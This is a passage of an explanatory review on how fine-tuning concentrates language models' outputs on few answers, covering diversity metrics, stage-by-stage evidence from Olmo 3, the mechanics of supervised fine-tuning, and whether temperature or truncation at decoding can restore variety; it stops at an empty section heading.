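# Distribution collapse caused by fine-tuning, and whether decoding-time interventions can reverse it

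## What is distribution collapse, and what would it mean to reverse it?

Distribution collapse is the concentration of a language model's probability on a few of the acceptable answers to a prompt. When sent the same request many times, a pretrained model, which has only learned to continue text, gives varied replies, many of them useless. Fine-tuning it into an assistant makes the replies better but more alike. An assistant asked for a joke in five separate conversations may tell the same one every time. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, report that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 keeps answering "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city, and that 59% of the stories in one dataset written by the older GPT-4 open with "Once upon a time".

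When a question has one right answer, training is meant to produce this concentration. It does harm when people want many different samples, as in fiction, brainstorming, simulated opinion surveys or repeated attempts at a hard problem. The lost variety might be recovered during decoding, when software chooses words from the model's probabilities without changing its weights. Whether that can work depends on what training did to the missing answers.

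### From token probabilities to whole answers

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a fantasy story that breaks off at "The battle that ensued". The next token is "was" with probability 70.3%, "lasted" with 9.5%, and "between" with 6.2%, while a very large number of other tokens share the rest. A random draw from these probabilities picks the next token, which is added to the text, and the process repeats.

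The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these steps:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. The multiplication matters a good deal for collapse. If each of the twenty tokens of a joke has probability 0.8, the joke as a whole comes up about 1% of the time. Raise each token to 0.99 and the same joke comes up 82% of the time.

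Two kinds of setting change how tokens are sampled without changing the model. Temperature, $T$, divides every logit before the softmax, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling. Values above 1 flatten the distribution and values below 1 sharpen it, but the order of the tokens never changes. In the battle example, a temperature of 3 lowers the probability of "was" from 70.3% to 11.9%, and the combined probability of the six continuations that Nguyen and colleagues list from 94% to 35%. The other 65% goes to tokens that previously shared about 6%. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, call this region the unreliable tail. It contains tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together probable enough to derail a text.

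Truncation sampling removes the least probable tokens before sampling. Top-k keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Min-p, which Nguyen and colleagues proposed, keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most probable token's. In their example, a sentence about rainbows and the dispersion of "light", top-p at temperature 3 still keeps "moisture" and "a", while min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight".

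A base model is the product of the first, long training on text, and all later training is post-training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, study Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy from every stage of a typical training sequence. The base model learned from about six trillion tokens. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then raised the probability of example answers. Next, preference training used pairs of answers in which one is treated as better. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded the model's own answers when a program could check that they were right. Karouzos and colleagues find that the finished assistants' answers vary far less in meaning than the base model's, though the stage that reduces this variation most differs between training recipes.

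### Two other faults with similar names

*Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists ten replies from an ordinarily fine-tuned model to the prompt "Tell me a funny joke". Four are about a chicken that goes to a séance to get to the other side, and three are about scientists who don't trust atoms because they make up everything. The other three are about a toothless bear, a chicken in a playground, and a fish that hits a wall. Someone who saw only one reply could not detect the problem, which is the repetition across replies.

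Repetition within one text is a different fault from distribution collapse. Holtzman and colleagues showed that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, falls into loops when decoding always seeks the most probable continuation, and that each repeat of a phrase makes the next more likely. Looping has reappeared in models that write out long chains of reasoning. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave such models competition mathematics problems and always chose the most probable token. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for the larger model whose outputs it had learned to imitate. Raising the temperature removes most of the looping, but this isn't evidence that it reverses collapse, because a model can give the same joke five times without looping, and a looping model may loop on something new each time.

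"Model collapse" is a decay over generations of models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a small model on text, trained a successor on the first model's output, and repeated the process. Rare events vanish first, and in the limit the distribution shrinks towards a single point. *RAG Collapse* (2026) explains the mechanism with a die. If you roll a fair die ten times, there is about a one in six chance that no 2 turns up. If you then reweight the die to match those ten rolls, it will never show a 2 again.

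Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 publications, including one that is sometimes called "mode collapse". They also argue that many of the more pessimistic results assume that developers discard all earlier data at every round of training, which developers do not do. Distribution collapse already occurs in single models, without successive models being trained on earlier models' output, and Schaeffer and colleagues list it among the problems that deserve attention instead of model collapse.

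### Measuring variety

The example below uses the ten jokes and treats each distinct joke's share of the sample (0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1) as its probability under the model. These are rough estimates because they come from only ten draws.

Entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, measures how uncertain the next draw is. It is zero when one answer has all the probability. Its exponential, $e^H$, is easier to interpret because it gives an effective number of answers. Four equally likely jokes give exactly 4, and the ten replies, with their five different jokes, give 4.1.

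Collision probability is the chance that two independent samples are the same, $C = \sum_i p_i^2$. For the jokes it is 0.28, and its reciprocal gives another effective number, 3.6. The two effective numbers differ because squaring gives common answers more weight. Both belong to a family of measures that runs from a plain count of different answers (5 here) to the reciprocal of the largest share (2.5). *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) recommends measures near the counting end for judging diversity, because they are more sensitive to rare items, and measures near the other end for detecting duplicates. So two studies that use different measures can report different amounts of collapse from the same samples.

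*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) divides the model's collision probability by that of the population it is meant to represent, such as the people who answered a survey. A ratio of 2 means the model offers half as many effective choices as the people did. A ratio below 1 means the model varies too much, as some did on programming tasks, where the four models' ratios started out between 0.74 and 1.64.

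All of these measures depend on what counts as the same answer. If the ten replies are compared character by character, the séance joke splits into three versions, which differ in whether they include "Q:" and whether they use a full stop or an exclamation mark. That makes seven different answers and raises the effective number from 4.1 to 6.3, even though the replies contain no additional jokes. *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (2023) shows the same effect in 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT. Removing exact duplicates left 348, and stripping opening phrases and formatting left 128. After retellings of the same pun were grouped, the 25 most frequent jokes covered 917 of the 1,008.

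Grouping puns by hand for every experiment is impractical, so researchers use a second model to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Mean embedding distance is the average distance between all pairs of answers. If two of three answers are identical and the third is unrelated, the distances are 0, 1 and 1, and the mean is 0.67. Because the measure has a ceiling, it changes little when variety is already high. Answers spread evenly over two unrelated kinds give 0.5, over four kinds 0.75, and over a hundred 0.99.

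Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, designed their measure to avoid this. They put the similarities of all pairs of $n$ answers into a table, divide by $n$, and take the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix. These are never negative and sum to one, so they behave like probabilities, and the Vendi score is the exponential of their entropy:

$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

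The Vendi score runs from 1, when all answers are identical, to $n$, when none of the $n$ answers resembles another. Two answers with similarity 0.5 score 1.75. If similarity is 1 for the same joke and 0 otherwise, the ten jokes score 4.1, the same as their effective number above. Doubling the number of equally common kinds of answer doubles the score. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), a taxonomy of such tools, places it in a family of measures, most of which can be read as an effective number.

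A model's stories can become more varied in wording while becoming less varied in meaning. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 stories per prompt from the Olmo 3 base model and the finished reasoning model. From the base model to the finished one, a score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while mean embedding distance, which measures differences in meaning, fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The finished model was telling much the same story in different words. Some of the rise in the wording score may come from base models repeating phrases within a story, which would lower their score. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) measures variety in meaning by assigning each story semantic labels and calculating the entropy of the labels. It also finds that assistants score well below their base models.

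These measures don't account for whether the answers are any good, so a model that produced random letters would score well. Banayeeanzade and colleagues therefore measure validity alongside diversity. Validity is the share of the model's probability that falls on acceptable answers. Diversity is the effective number of answers within that share, divided by the number of acceptable answers that exist. If a model asked for a random US state names a real one 90% of the time and spreads those answers evenly over five states, its validity is 0.9 and its diversity is 5/50, or 0.1.

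### The 2022 discussion and its correction

Much of the discussion of "mode collapse" in language models goes back to a 2022 forum post by the pseudonymous writer Janus, who borrowed the term from work on image generators. Janus compared OpenAI's text-davinci-002 with a base model and found odd, fixed patterns in its output, including a strong tendency to give 97 as a "random" number between 0 and 100. The post attributed these patterns to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of preference training in which a model fitted to human judgements scores the language model's answers, and the language model is trained to produce answers that score higher.

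It later emerged that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* describes the method as supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and highly scored model samples. OpenAI did use RLHF to train the model's successor, text-davinci-003.

A 2023 follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, ran the number prompts on that successor. The fixation on 97 was gone, and no model consistently had the lowest entropy across several prompts. The post suggested that RLHF might even protect variety, because its KL penalty discourages the model from departing from a reference model. But the evidence was thin, since it came from a handful of prompts, nearly all of which called for a number.

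The writer gwern objected in the comments that entropy per token was the wrong measure. An OpenAI model trained to produce positive sentiment had reportedly ended every story at a wedding party, yet its token probabilities could have looked normal because there are many ways to word a story that ends at a wedding. In gwern's experience, text-davinci-003 was the more collapsed of the two models, especially in poetry, and gwern expected distances between embeddings to show this. The post's author replied that they had tried embeddings and got large distances for similar completions. The correction therefore settled how one model had been trained, but provided little evidence that RLHF doesn't cause collapse.

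### Three forms that collapse could take

A low diversity score does not show what happened to the missing answers. Suppose a base model divides its probability among four good jokes and a piece of garbled text, each treated as a single token so that one draw decides the answer. The table gives invented numbers for three ways post-training might change this distribution, all of which make joke A dominant.

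| Answer | Base model | Sharpened | Reordered | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke A | 40% | 82% | 82% | almost 100% |
| Joke B | 25% | 12.5% | 5% | one in a billion |
| Joke C | 20% | 5.1% | 2% | one in a billion |
| Joke D | 10% | 0.3% | 1% | one in a billion |
| Garbled text | 5% | 0.02% | 10% | one in a billion |

Sharpening keeps the answers in the same order but increases the ratios between their probabilities. The probabilities in that column are the base model's, raised to the fourth power and rescaled, so sampling at temperature 4 recovers the base model's distribution exactly. If real collapse looked like this, changing the temperature would reverse it, but a single temperature would work only if the sharpening were the same at every token and for every prompt.

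Temperature and cut-offs cannot undo reordering. Every temperature leaves the garbled text more probable than joke B, and every cut-off that admits joke B also admits the garbled text. A repair during decoding therefore needs some information about which answers are good. It might use a different prompt to shift the ranking, the base model's probabilities to adjust the choice of each token, or a judge to reject bad samples.

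Answers that are out of reach have become as improbable as nonsense. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so joke B would still turn up about once in a billion draws, but flattening the distribution boosts thousands of meaningless tokens at least as much as it boosts the joke. The information needed to recover the joke has to come from the base model, if it is still available, or from further training. A new prompt could help only if the joke is out of reach from this prompt but not from others.

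Truncation alone can also make answers unreachable. Banayeeanzade and colleagues track the share of acceptable answers that remain reachable after a cut-off at every step. If each of ten steps keeps 80% of the acceptable continuations, about 11% of the acceptable answers remain.

Their experiments suggest that the form of collapse depends on the task. They applied a cut-off to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an assistant model from Meta, using the number of acceptable tokens at each step but not which tokens they were. When asked for a random US state, the model could then reach full validity and full diversity together, so the states must already have been at the top of its ranking. The same cut-off did not achieve this for random digits. The study does not establish how much of the disorder in the ranking was already present in the base models, so it cannot by itself show that post-training was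 the cause. The web essay *Generative AI mode collapse* claims more broadly that temperature becomes useless after post-training because the samples stay the same at every setting. This cannot be strictly true, since any change of temperature changes the probabilities, but it is a fair description of cases where the answers are out of reach and changing the temperature produces nothing useful.

The criterion for success also needs to be set in advance. The weakest test is whether the amount of variety returns. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026), raising the temperature of an OLMo model to about 1.9 brought the entropy of its continuations up to that of the training data, but the continuations did not match the data's distribution. The strictest test is whether decoding recovers the base model's own distribution, including its garbled text, which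 few users want. For most purposes, the relevant test is whether decoding yields more answers that differ in meaning while keeping validity at the post-trained model's level. Simulated survey respondents need a stricter test than this, because their answers must also occur as often as they do among people.

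## How much diversity is lost, and at which stage of training?

Widely used chatbots often give very similar answers when sampled repeatedly on the same request, even when it has no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. For each model and request, they averaged the embedding similarity over all pairs of answers. The average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, while answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two of Alibaba's Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

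A similarity of 0.8 is less extreme than it looks in the comparison with unrelated requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) examined pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and another of time as a thief. The median similarity of such pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers sorted answers into ideas. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61% of all same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, even with min-p sampling at temperature 2. The models therefore repeat ideas more than a shared topic explains, but a varied set of answers and a collapsed one differ by only about 0.1 on this scale.

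Counting ideas gives a clearer picture. Jiang and colleagues had described 1,250 metaphors about time as forming two groups, with time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues used a language model to label the comparison in each of 2,150 such answers, which came from 43 of the original study's models. The river appeared in 90% of them and weaving in 3%, and many rarer comparisons shared the rest. In 750 answers from 15 commercial models the river's share was 80.5%. That is severe concentration, but the rarer metaphors do turn up at ordinary settings, so across the pool they aren't out of reach. (The researchers did not check whether every model produces them.)

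It is also unclear how much of this is a fault. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and neither study measured how often people would choose it. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but discarded the answers because they suspected language models had written most of them.

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured how varied models' factual claims are. They sent 27 models 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, split the answers into about 70 million claims, and grouped the claims that implied each other. Their score is the effective number of claims, $e^H$, after trimming the samples so that each covers about the same share of what its source would eventually produce. GPT-5 scored highest among the models, with 2,621. The top 40 Google results for each topic scored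 3,110, which the researchers consider an underestimate. GPT-5 was therefore about 16% less varied than search. A University of Copenhagen press release about the study, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), wrongly gives the shortfall as 18.7%, which is how much more varied search was than GPT-5.

In every model family except Qwen, though, newer models made more varied claims than older ones. Models also made more varied claims when they could draw on retrieved web pages. Larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones.

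Neither study shows that fine-tuning caused the lack of diversity. Jiang and colleagues leave the causes to future work and list pretraining data as one possibility. Wright and colleagues did not test base models, which might also produce less diverse text than forty web pages by many different authors.

### Losses at each stage in Olmo 3

To find the stage at which diversity is lost, researchers need to sample a base model and all its descendants in the same way. Karouzos and colleagues did this with 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, which covered summaries, programming, mathematics, factual questions, instructions, stories, and users' questions on contested subjects. For each prompt they drew 16 answers at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. Where a model wrote out its reasoning first, they compared only the final answers.

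The 13 models are the base model and three lines of descent from it:

- **Think** models write out their reasoning. Their supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used about 2.3 million worked answers from just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Preference training followed, by direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) came last.
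- **Instruct** models answer directly. Their developers started from the Think model as it stood after SFT, and fine-tuned it again on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. They then applied the same two later stages.
- **RL-Zero** models skip the first two stages. Their developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, in six versions with different kinds of reward.

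The table gives the change in mean embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | SFT | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The distance falls from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the finished Think model and 0.11 in the finished Instruct model. The Vendi score, the effective number of different answers among the 16, falls from 3.4 to about 1.8. The losses are larger on some of the tasks where variety matters most. Both finished models keep 22% of the base model's diversity on PRISM, a set of questions about values and controversial subjects, and 37% on stories.

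Most of the lost variety is in meaning. The pattern in Think's stories also appears on PRISM, where the wording score triples, from 0.24 to 0.74, while embedding distance falls from 0.41 to 0.09. Mathematics is an exception, since the wording score also falls, from 0.45 to 0.32 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

A third score suggests that the range of viewpoints may shrink more slowly than embedding distance. Karouzos and colleagues ran pairs of answers through a classifier that estimates whether one text implies or contradicts another. A score above 1 means that contradictions outweigh agreements. On PRISM, the base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95. Think's answers still contradict each other about as often as they agree, even though their embeddings are close together. The researchers could not tell whether this reflects a real range of opinion or inconsistency.

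### A partial recovery, and a line that barely collapsed

In the Instruct line, developers unintentionally tested whether collapse can be reversed by training an already collapsed model on broader data. On the median task, the model regained 40% of its lost diversity, but recovery varied widely between tasks. Calculated from the study's per-task distances, recovery was 89% on TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions), 85% on algebra, 13% on PRISM and 12% on stories. On WildBench, a collection of difficult requests from real users, the model became even less varied.

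Some of the recovered variety came with a drop in quality. On one set of news summaries, the retrained model regained 71% of the lost diversity, but an AI judge rated its summaries better than the reference summaries only 20% of the time, down from 97%. On algebra, accuracy fell from 76% to 56%, although variety also increased greatly among the correct answers. The experiment shows that further training can make a collapsed model's outputs more varied, but not whether that variety was still latent in the weights, because the model could have learned it from the 2.2 million new examples.

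The RL-Zero models kept the base model's variety (93%) partly because they remained close to the base model. On GSM8K they answered 50% to 61% of questions correctly at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. An AI judge rated the finished Think and Instruct models' stories above the base model's in 97% of comparisons, and RL-Zero's in about half. Reinforcement learning therefore need not cause a large collapse when applied to a base model, but this result doesn't show that a developer can skip the first two stages and still get a good assistant.

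### Why earlier studies blamed different stages

Earlier studies disagreed about which stage of training causes the loss of diversity. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta et al., 2023) found that RLHF made summaries less varied than SFT did. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony, Grinsztajn et al., 2024) also linked the loss to the reward stage, in creative tasks. *Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven et al., 2025) found the steepest drop at DPO when models wrote stories, while *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (Dang, Baek et al., 2025) attributed the loss to SFT.

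The Olmo figures suggest that each could be right about the models it examined. A training stage can only remove diversity that earlier stages have left. DPO lowered diversity by 4 points in the Think line and 23 in the Instruct line, probably because Think had little left to lose by then. The choice of task matters just as much, because the stage with the largest loss differs between benchmarks. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the Instruct line lost 73% of the base model's diversity at SFT and 4% at DPO. On CRUXEval, where the model has to work out what a program does, it lost 9% at SFT and 63% at DPO.

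Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the training data determines where collapse happens. That is plausible, since two teacher models offer a narrow range of answers to imitate, but the evidence is one comparison between two lines that also differ in their starting point and in whether they write out reasoning. A clean test would be to train the same base model twice with the same method, once on answers from two teachers and once on answers from twenty.

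### Removing errors and narrowing the right answers

Training can make a model's answers less varied simply by removing mistakes, which is desirable. To check whether correct answers also become less varied, Karouzos and colleagues measured embedding distance on six tasks where a program can check the answers, once over all 16 answers and once over only the correct ones. If the distance shrinks across all answers but not among the correct ones, training has only removed errors. If it also shrinks among the correct ones, training has removed some acceptable answers too.

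According to the study, real narrowing makes up 83% of the loss on IFEval, which tests whether models obey checkable instructions about format. The share is 57% to 64% on the mathematics tasks, 38% on MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and under 10% on HumanEval. The MBPP figure looks wrong. In the study's own averages, the distance between programs fell from 0.291 in the base model to 0.089 in Think, and the distance between correct programs from 0.196 to 0.064. The second drop is about 65% of the first, not 38%.

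The method is also biased because it needs at least two correct answers to a problem. The base model's average leaves out problems that model rarely solves, so the two models' averages cover different problems. The split is unavailable for stories and contested questions, where no program can identify the wrong answers and where a loss of variety does the most harm.

Even the base model's correct answers to mathematics problems varied little. On GSM8K, about 8 or 9 of its 16 answers were correct, and these amounted to 1.7 effectively different answers. Think got about 15 correct, which amounted to 1.3. The two models differ mainly in how often an attempt is correct, as both solve about 95% of the problems when given 16 attempts.

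Majority voting, which takes the most common of 16 answers as the final one, raised the base model's score on GSM8K by 24 points and Think's by 0.4. Think was already right 93% of the time, so it could gain at most 7 points. Karouzos and colleagues attribute its small gain to its near-identical correct answers, but identical correct answers do no harm in a vote, and voting helps when the wrong answers differ from each other.

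The link between diversity and gains from voting is easier to judge when models are equally accurate. On algebra, one of the RL-Zero models and the Think model with its reasoning switched off were each right about 49% of the time. Voting added 15 points for the RL-Zero model, whose correct answers were twice as varied, and 7 points for the Think model. On TruthfulQA, voting lowered every model's score because the most common answer was often the misconception the question was designed to test.

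Variety can also affect which model is better when a user can make several attempts. On HumanEval, Think solved 88% of problems on the first try and Instruct solved 81%. Within 16 tries, Instruct solved 98% and Think 96%. Instruct's correct programs also differed more in structure, although Think's were more varied when measured with ordinary text embeddings.

### How much narrowing does accuracy require?

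Board games allow a more exact version of the same split, because a computer can list every optimal move. Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, fine-tuned the Qwen3-8B model on noughts and crosses and three variants of it. They then compared the entropy of its moves with what they call the iso-accuracy entropy ceiling, the highest entropy that any player with the same accuracy could have. For a position with $n$ legal moves, of which $k$ are optimal, a player who chooses an optimal move with probability $p$ has a maximum entropy of

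$$H^{\max} = h_2(p) + p\log_2 k + (1-p)\log_2(n-k)$$

where $h_2(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. The first term is the uncertainty about whether the move will be optimal. The other two are the uncertainty about which move it will be, if the player spreads its choices evenly within each group.

Suppose there are six legal moves and two are optimal. A player who picks an optimal move 90% of the time can have an entropy of up to 0.47 + 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.57 bits, equivalent to about three equally likely moves. A perfect player who chooses evenly between the two optimal moves has 1 bit. A perfect player who always makes the same move has zero entropy, and accuracy does not explain that 1-bit difference.

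Fine-tuned models fell well below the ceiling. Their entropy dropped sharply within the first few passes through the training data, before accuracy had risen much. Models trained on one optimal move per position often became almost deterministic while still making many mistakes. When Sha and colleagues trained models on every optimal move for the same positions, the models stayed closer to the ceiling, and those that also wrote out reasoning kept competitive accuracy. So the narrowing came at least partly from training examples that showed only one of several equally good moves.

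The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The researchers sampled eight moves per position, which limits measured entropy to 3 bits, but the ceiling on a 25-square board can be higher. When it is, even a perfectly random player would appear to fall short. This affects the comparison with the ceiling much more than the comparison between training sets. Qwen3-8B also already had a reasoning mode, so the starting point was probably an assistant rather than a true base model.

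### Variety inside a single answer

The loss may also be smaller than it looks. Lake, Choi and Durrett argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) that post-trained models combine in one answer what a base model spreads over many. If a question has two defensible answers, a base model may give one in some samples and the other in the rest, while an assistant may set out both every time. The assistant's samples differ less from one another, but someone who reads only one of them learns more. Variety across samples is "distributional" pluralism, and variety within a single answer that covers the range of reasonable views is "Overton" pluralism. To tell them apart, the researchers had a model label answers as yes, no or both. They attribute most of the remaining drop in diversity to the removal of unhelpful content.

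In the metaphors about time, for example, most of the variety was inside answers that listed several metaphors, and a measure that compares whole answers could easily miss it. Schaeffer and colleagues found 132 of these lists in the newer set of 750 answers. The effective number of comparisons was 6.2 with the lists included, but 1.9 among the answers that gave only one metaphor.

Listing several possibilities in one answer works for questions of fact and opinion. It doesn't help with uses that need variety across samples, such as fiction, simulated surveys and repeated attempts at a hard problem. And if a model gives the same list every time, the distribution over lists has collapsed, even though each list contains several possibilities.

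### Does the Olmo evidence rule out a repair during decoding?

Karouzos and colleagues state in their abstract that diversity collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning when a finished model generates text. Their experiments don't support such a broad claim. The only inference-time change they made to the trained models was to insert an empty reasoning passage, so that the Think models answered without writing out their reasoning. They didn't try other prompts or use the base model to help the trained ones, and they varied the temperature only on the base model.

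In their per-task results, suppressing the reasoning recovered much of the lost diversity on two of the three summarization tasks and some of it on the third, although they write that it recovered none on any task.

| Task | Diversity: base | Diversity: Think | Diversity: Think, no reasoning | Quality: Think | Quality: Think, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (Reddit posts) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 | 38% | 13% |
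| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 | 98% | 50% |
| XSum (news) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 | 96% | 74% |
| WritingPrompts (stories) | 0.540 | 0.199 | 0.245 | 97% | 93% |

Diversity here is mean embedding distance. Quality is how often an AI judge rated the output above a reference summary or, for stories, above the base model's story. On TL;DR, suppressing the reasoning restored 84% of the lost diversity, but the summaries became worse than the base model's, which beat the reference 26% of the time. This fails the previous section's standard of more variety at the same validity. The stories came closest to meeting it, with a small gain in diversity and a small loss in quality. The researchers' description holds on most other tasks, and diversity fell by half on HumanEval.

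Suppressing the reasoning is also an odd test of whether variety can return, because the developers had trained these models to reason before answering, with little training in answering directly. Sha and colleagues got a different result when they made the same kind of switch with Qwen3-8B, which its developers built to work with or without reasoning. Before any further fine-tuning, its moves were much more varied when it answered directly than when it reasoned first. In three of the four games, answering directly lost little or no accuracy. A change at generation time can therefore restore some variety, at least in small games and in a model built for it.

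A more basic problem is that Karouzos and colleagues tested the effect of their sampling temperature only on the base model. They used 0.6 for every model to keep the comparison fair, and found that this made little difference to the base model, whose diversity was only 11% lower than at its recommended settings. The effect on the trained models could be much larger, because a low temperature exaggerates concentration more when a model's probability is already concentrated. A temperature of 0.6 turns a 70/30 choice between two tokens into 80/20, which cuts the less likely token's probability by a third. It turns a 95/5 choice into 99.3/0.7, which cuts the less likely token's probability by about 85%.

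Top-p then makes it worse, because software usually applies the temperature first and the cut-off second. If a trained model gives one continuation 86% and another 14% at some point in the text, a temperature of 0.6 raises the first to just over 95%. That is enough to satisfy a top-p of 0.95, so the cut-off deletes the second, and none of the 16 samples could contain it. The study would count that continuation as lost in training, although sampling the same model at temperature 1 with no cut-off would produce it about once in every seven draws.

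## Why does supervised fine-tuning narrow a model's answers to a few templates?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to give high probability to example answers. This pulls the model towards the mix of answers in the examples, so if the examples cover only a few of the acceptable answers, the model's answers will too.

### How the training objective copies the spread of the examples

Each training example pairs a prompt $x$ with an answer $y^*$. Training adjusts the model's weights, $\theta$, to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is

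$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

The loss is a sum over the tokens of the answer, and it reaches zero only if the model gives each one a probability of 1.

Suppose a model completes "Time is a" with "river" 40% of the time, "thief" 30%, "weaver" 20%, and other words 10%, and the training example uses "river". A training step raises the score of "river" in proportion to one minus its probability, and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's probability. The score of "river" rises by 0.6 units, while "thief" falls by 0.3 and "weaver" by 0.2. A nonsense word's score would hardly change, because its probability was already close to zero. "Thief" falls even though it is also a good answer, because the loss counts only the example's token as correct.

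Other examples can push "thief" back up. Averaged over the training data, the push on a token equals its share of the examples minus its probability under the model, so the pushes cancel only when the two are equal. If 90% of the examples say "river" and 10% say "thief", training moves the model towards 90% and 10%, and "weaver" towards zero. The same holds for whole answers. If $p$ is the distribution of example answers and $q$ is the model's, the expected loss is

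$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[-\log q(y)] = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The first term is the entropy of the examples, which training cannot change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from that of the examples and is zero only when the two are identical.

Fine-tuning datasets often contain only one answer per prompt. Chen, Liu and Meng (2026) argue in *SED-SFT* that the loss therefore drives the model to converge on that answer. This fairly describes the effect of a single example, and it fits the board-game experiments, where models trained on one optimal move per position became almost deterministic. But models also generalize between similar prompts, so the variety of answers across those prompts matters too. A model trained on a thousand requests for a story, each answered with a different kind of story, need not learn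 to write only one kind.

Springer and colleagues, in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, varied that spread while keeping the number of examples fixed. From two million short stories written by GPT-4o-mini and labelled by topic and type of narrator, they drew sets of about 200,000 that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics evenly. They then fine-tuned a 2.5-billion-parameter model on each set. Models trained on a wider variety of topics wrote stories with more varied topics, and the same pattern held for narrators when the sets covered 8, 12 or 23 types. This is close to a controlled test, which the Olmo 3 comparison was not, because the starting model and training method were also the same.

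The researchers explain the effect by splitting an answer into a plan $z$, such as a story's topic and setting, and the text that carries it out:

$$P^\star(y \mid x) = \sum_z R^\star(z \mid x)\, Q^\star(y \mid x, z)$$

Here $R^\star$ describes which plans the fine-tuning examples choose, and $Q^\star$ describes how they turn a plan into a good answer. Developers mainly want the model to learn $Q^\star$. But the model lowers the loss by matching the product of the two, so it also learns $R^\star$, the examples' narrow choice of plans. Springer and colleagues' remedy, annotation-anchored training, tries to preserve the pretrained model's choice of plans.

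Larger models might collapse further because they fit the examples more closely. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, Springer and colleagues found that stories became more varied with size among base models but less varied among assistants. Those assistants also had preference training, so SFT may not be the whole cause. In models the researchers trained with SFT alone, the entropy gap between the base and fine-tuned models was 1.38 at 0.6 billion parameters, 1.83 at 1 billion and 1.68 at 2.5 billion, so it did not grow steadily with size.

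### Neglect and forgetting

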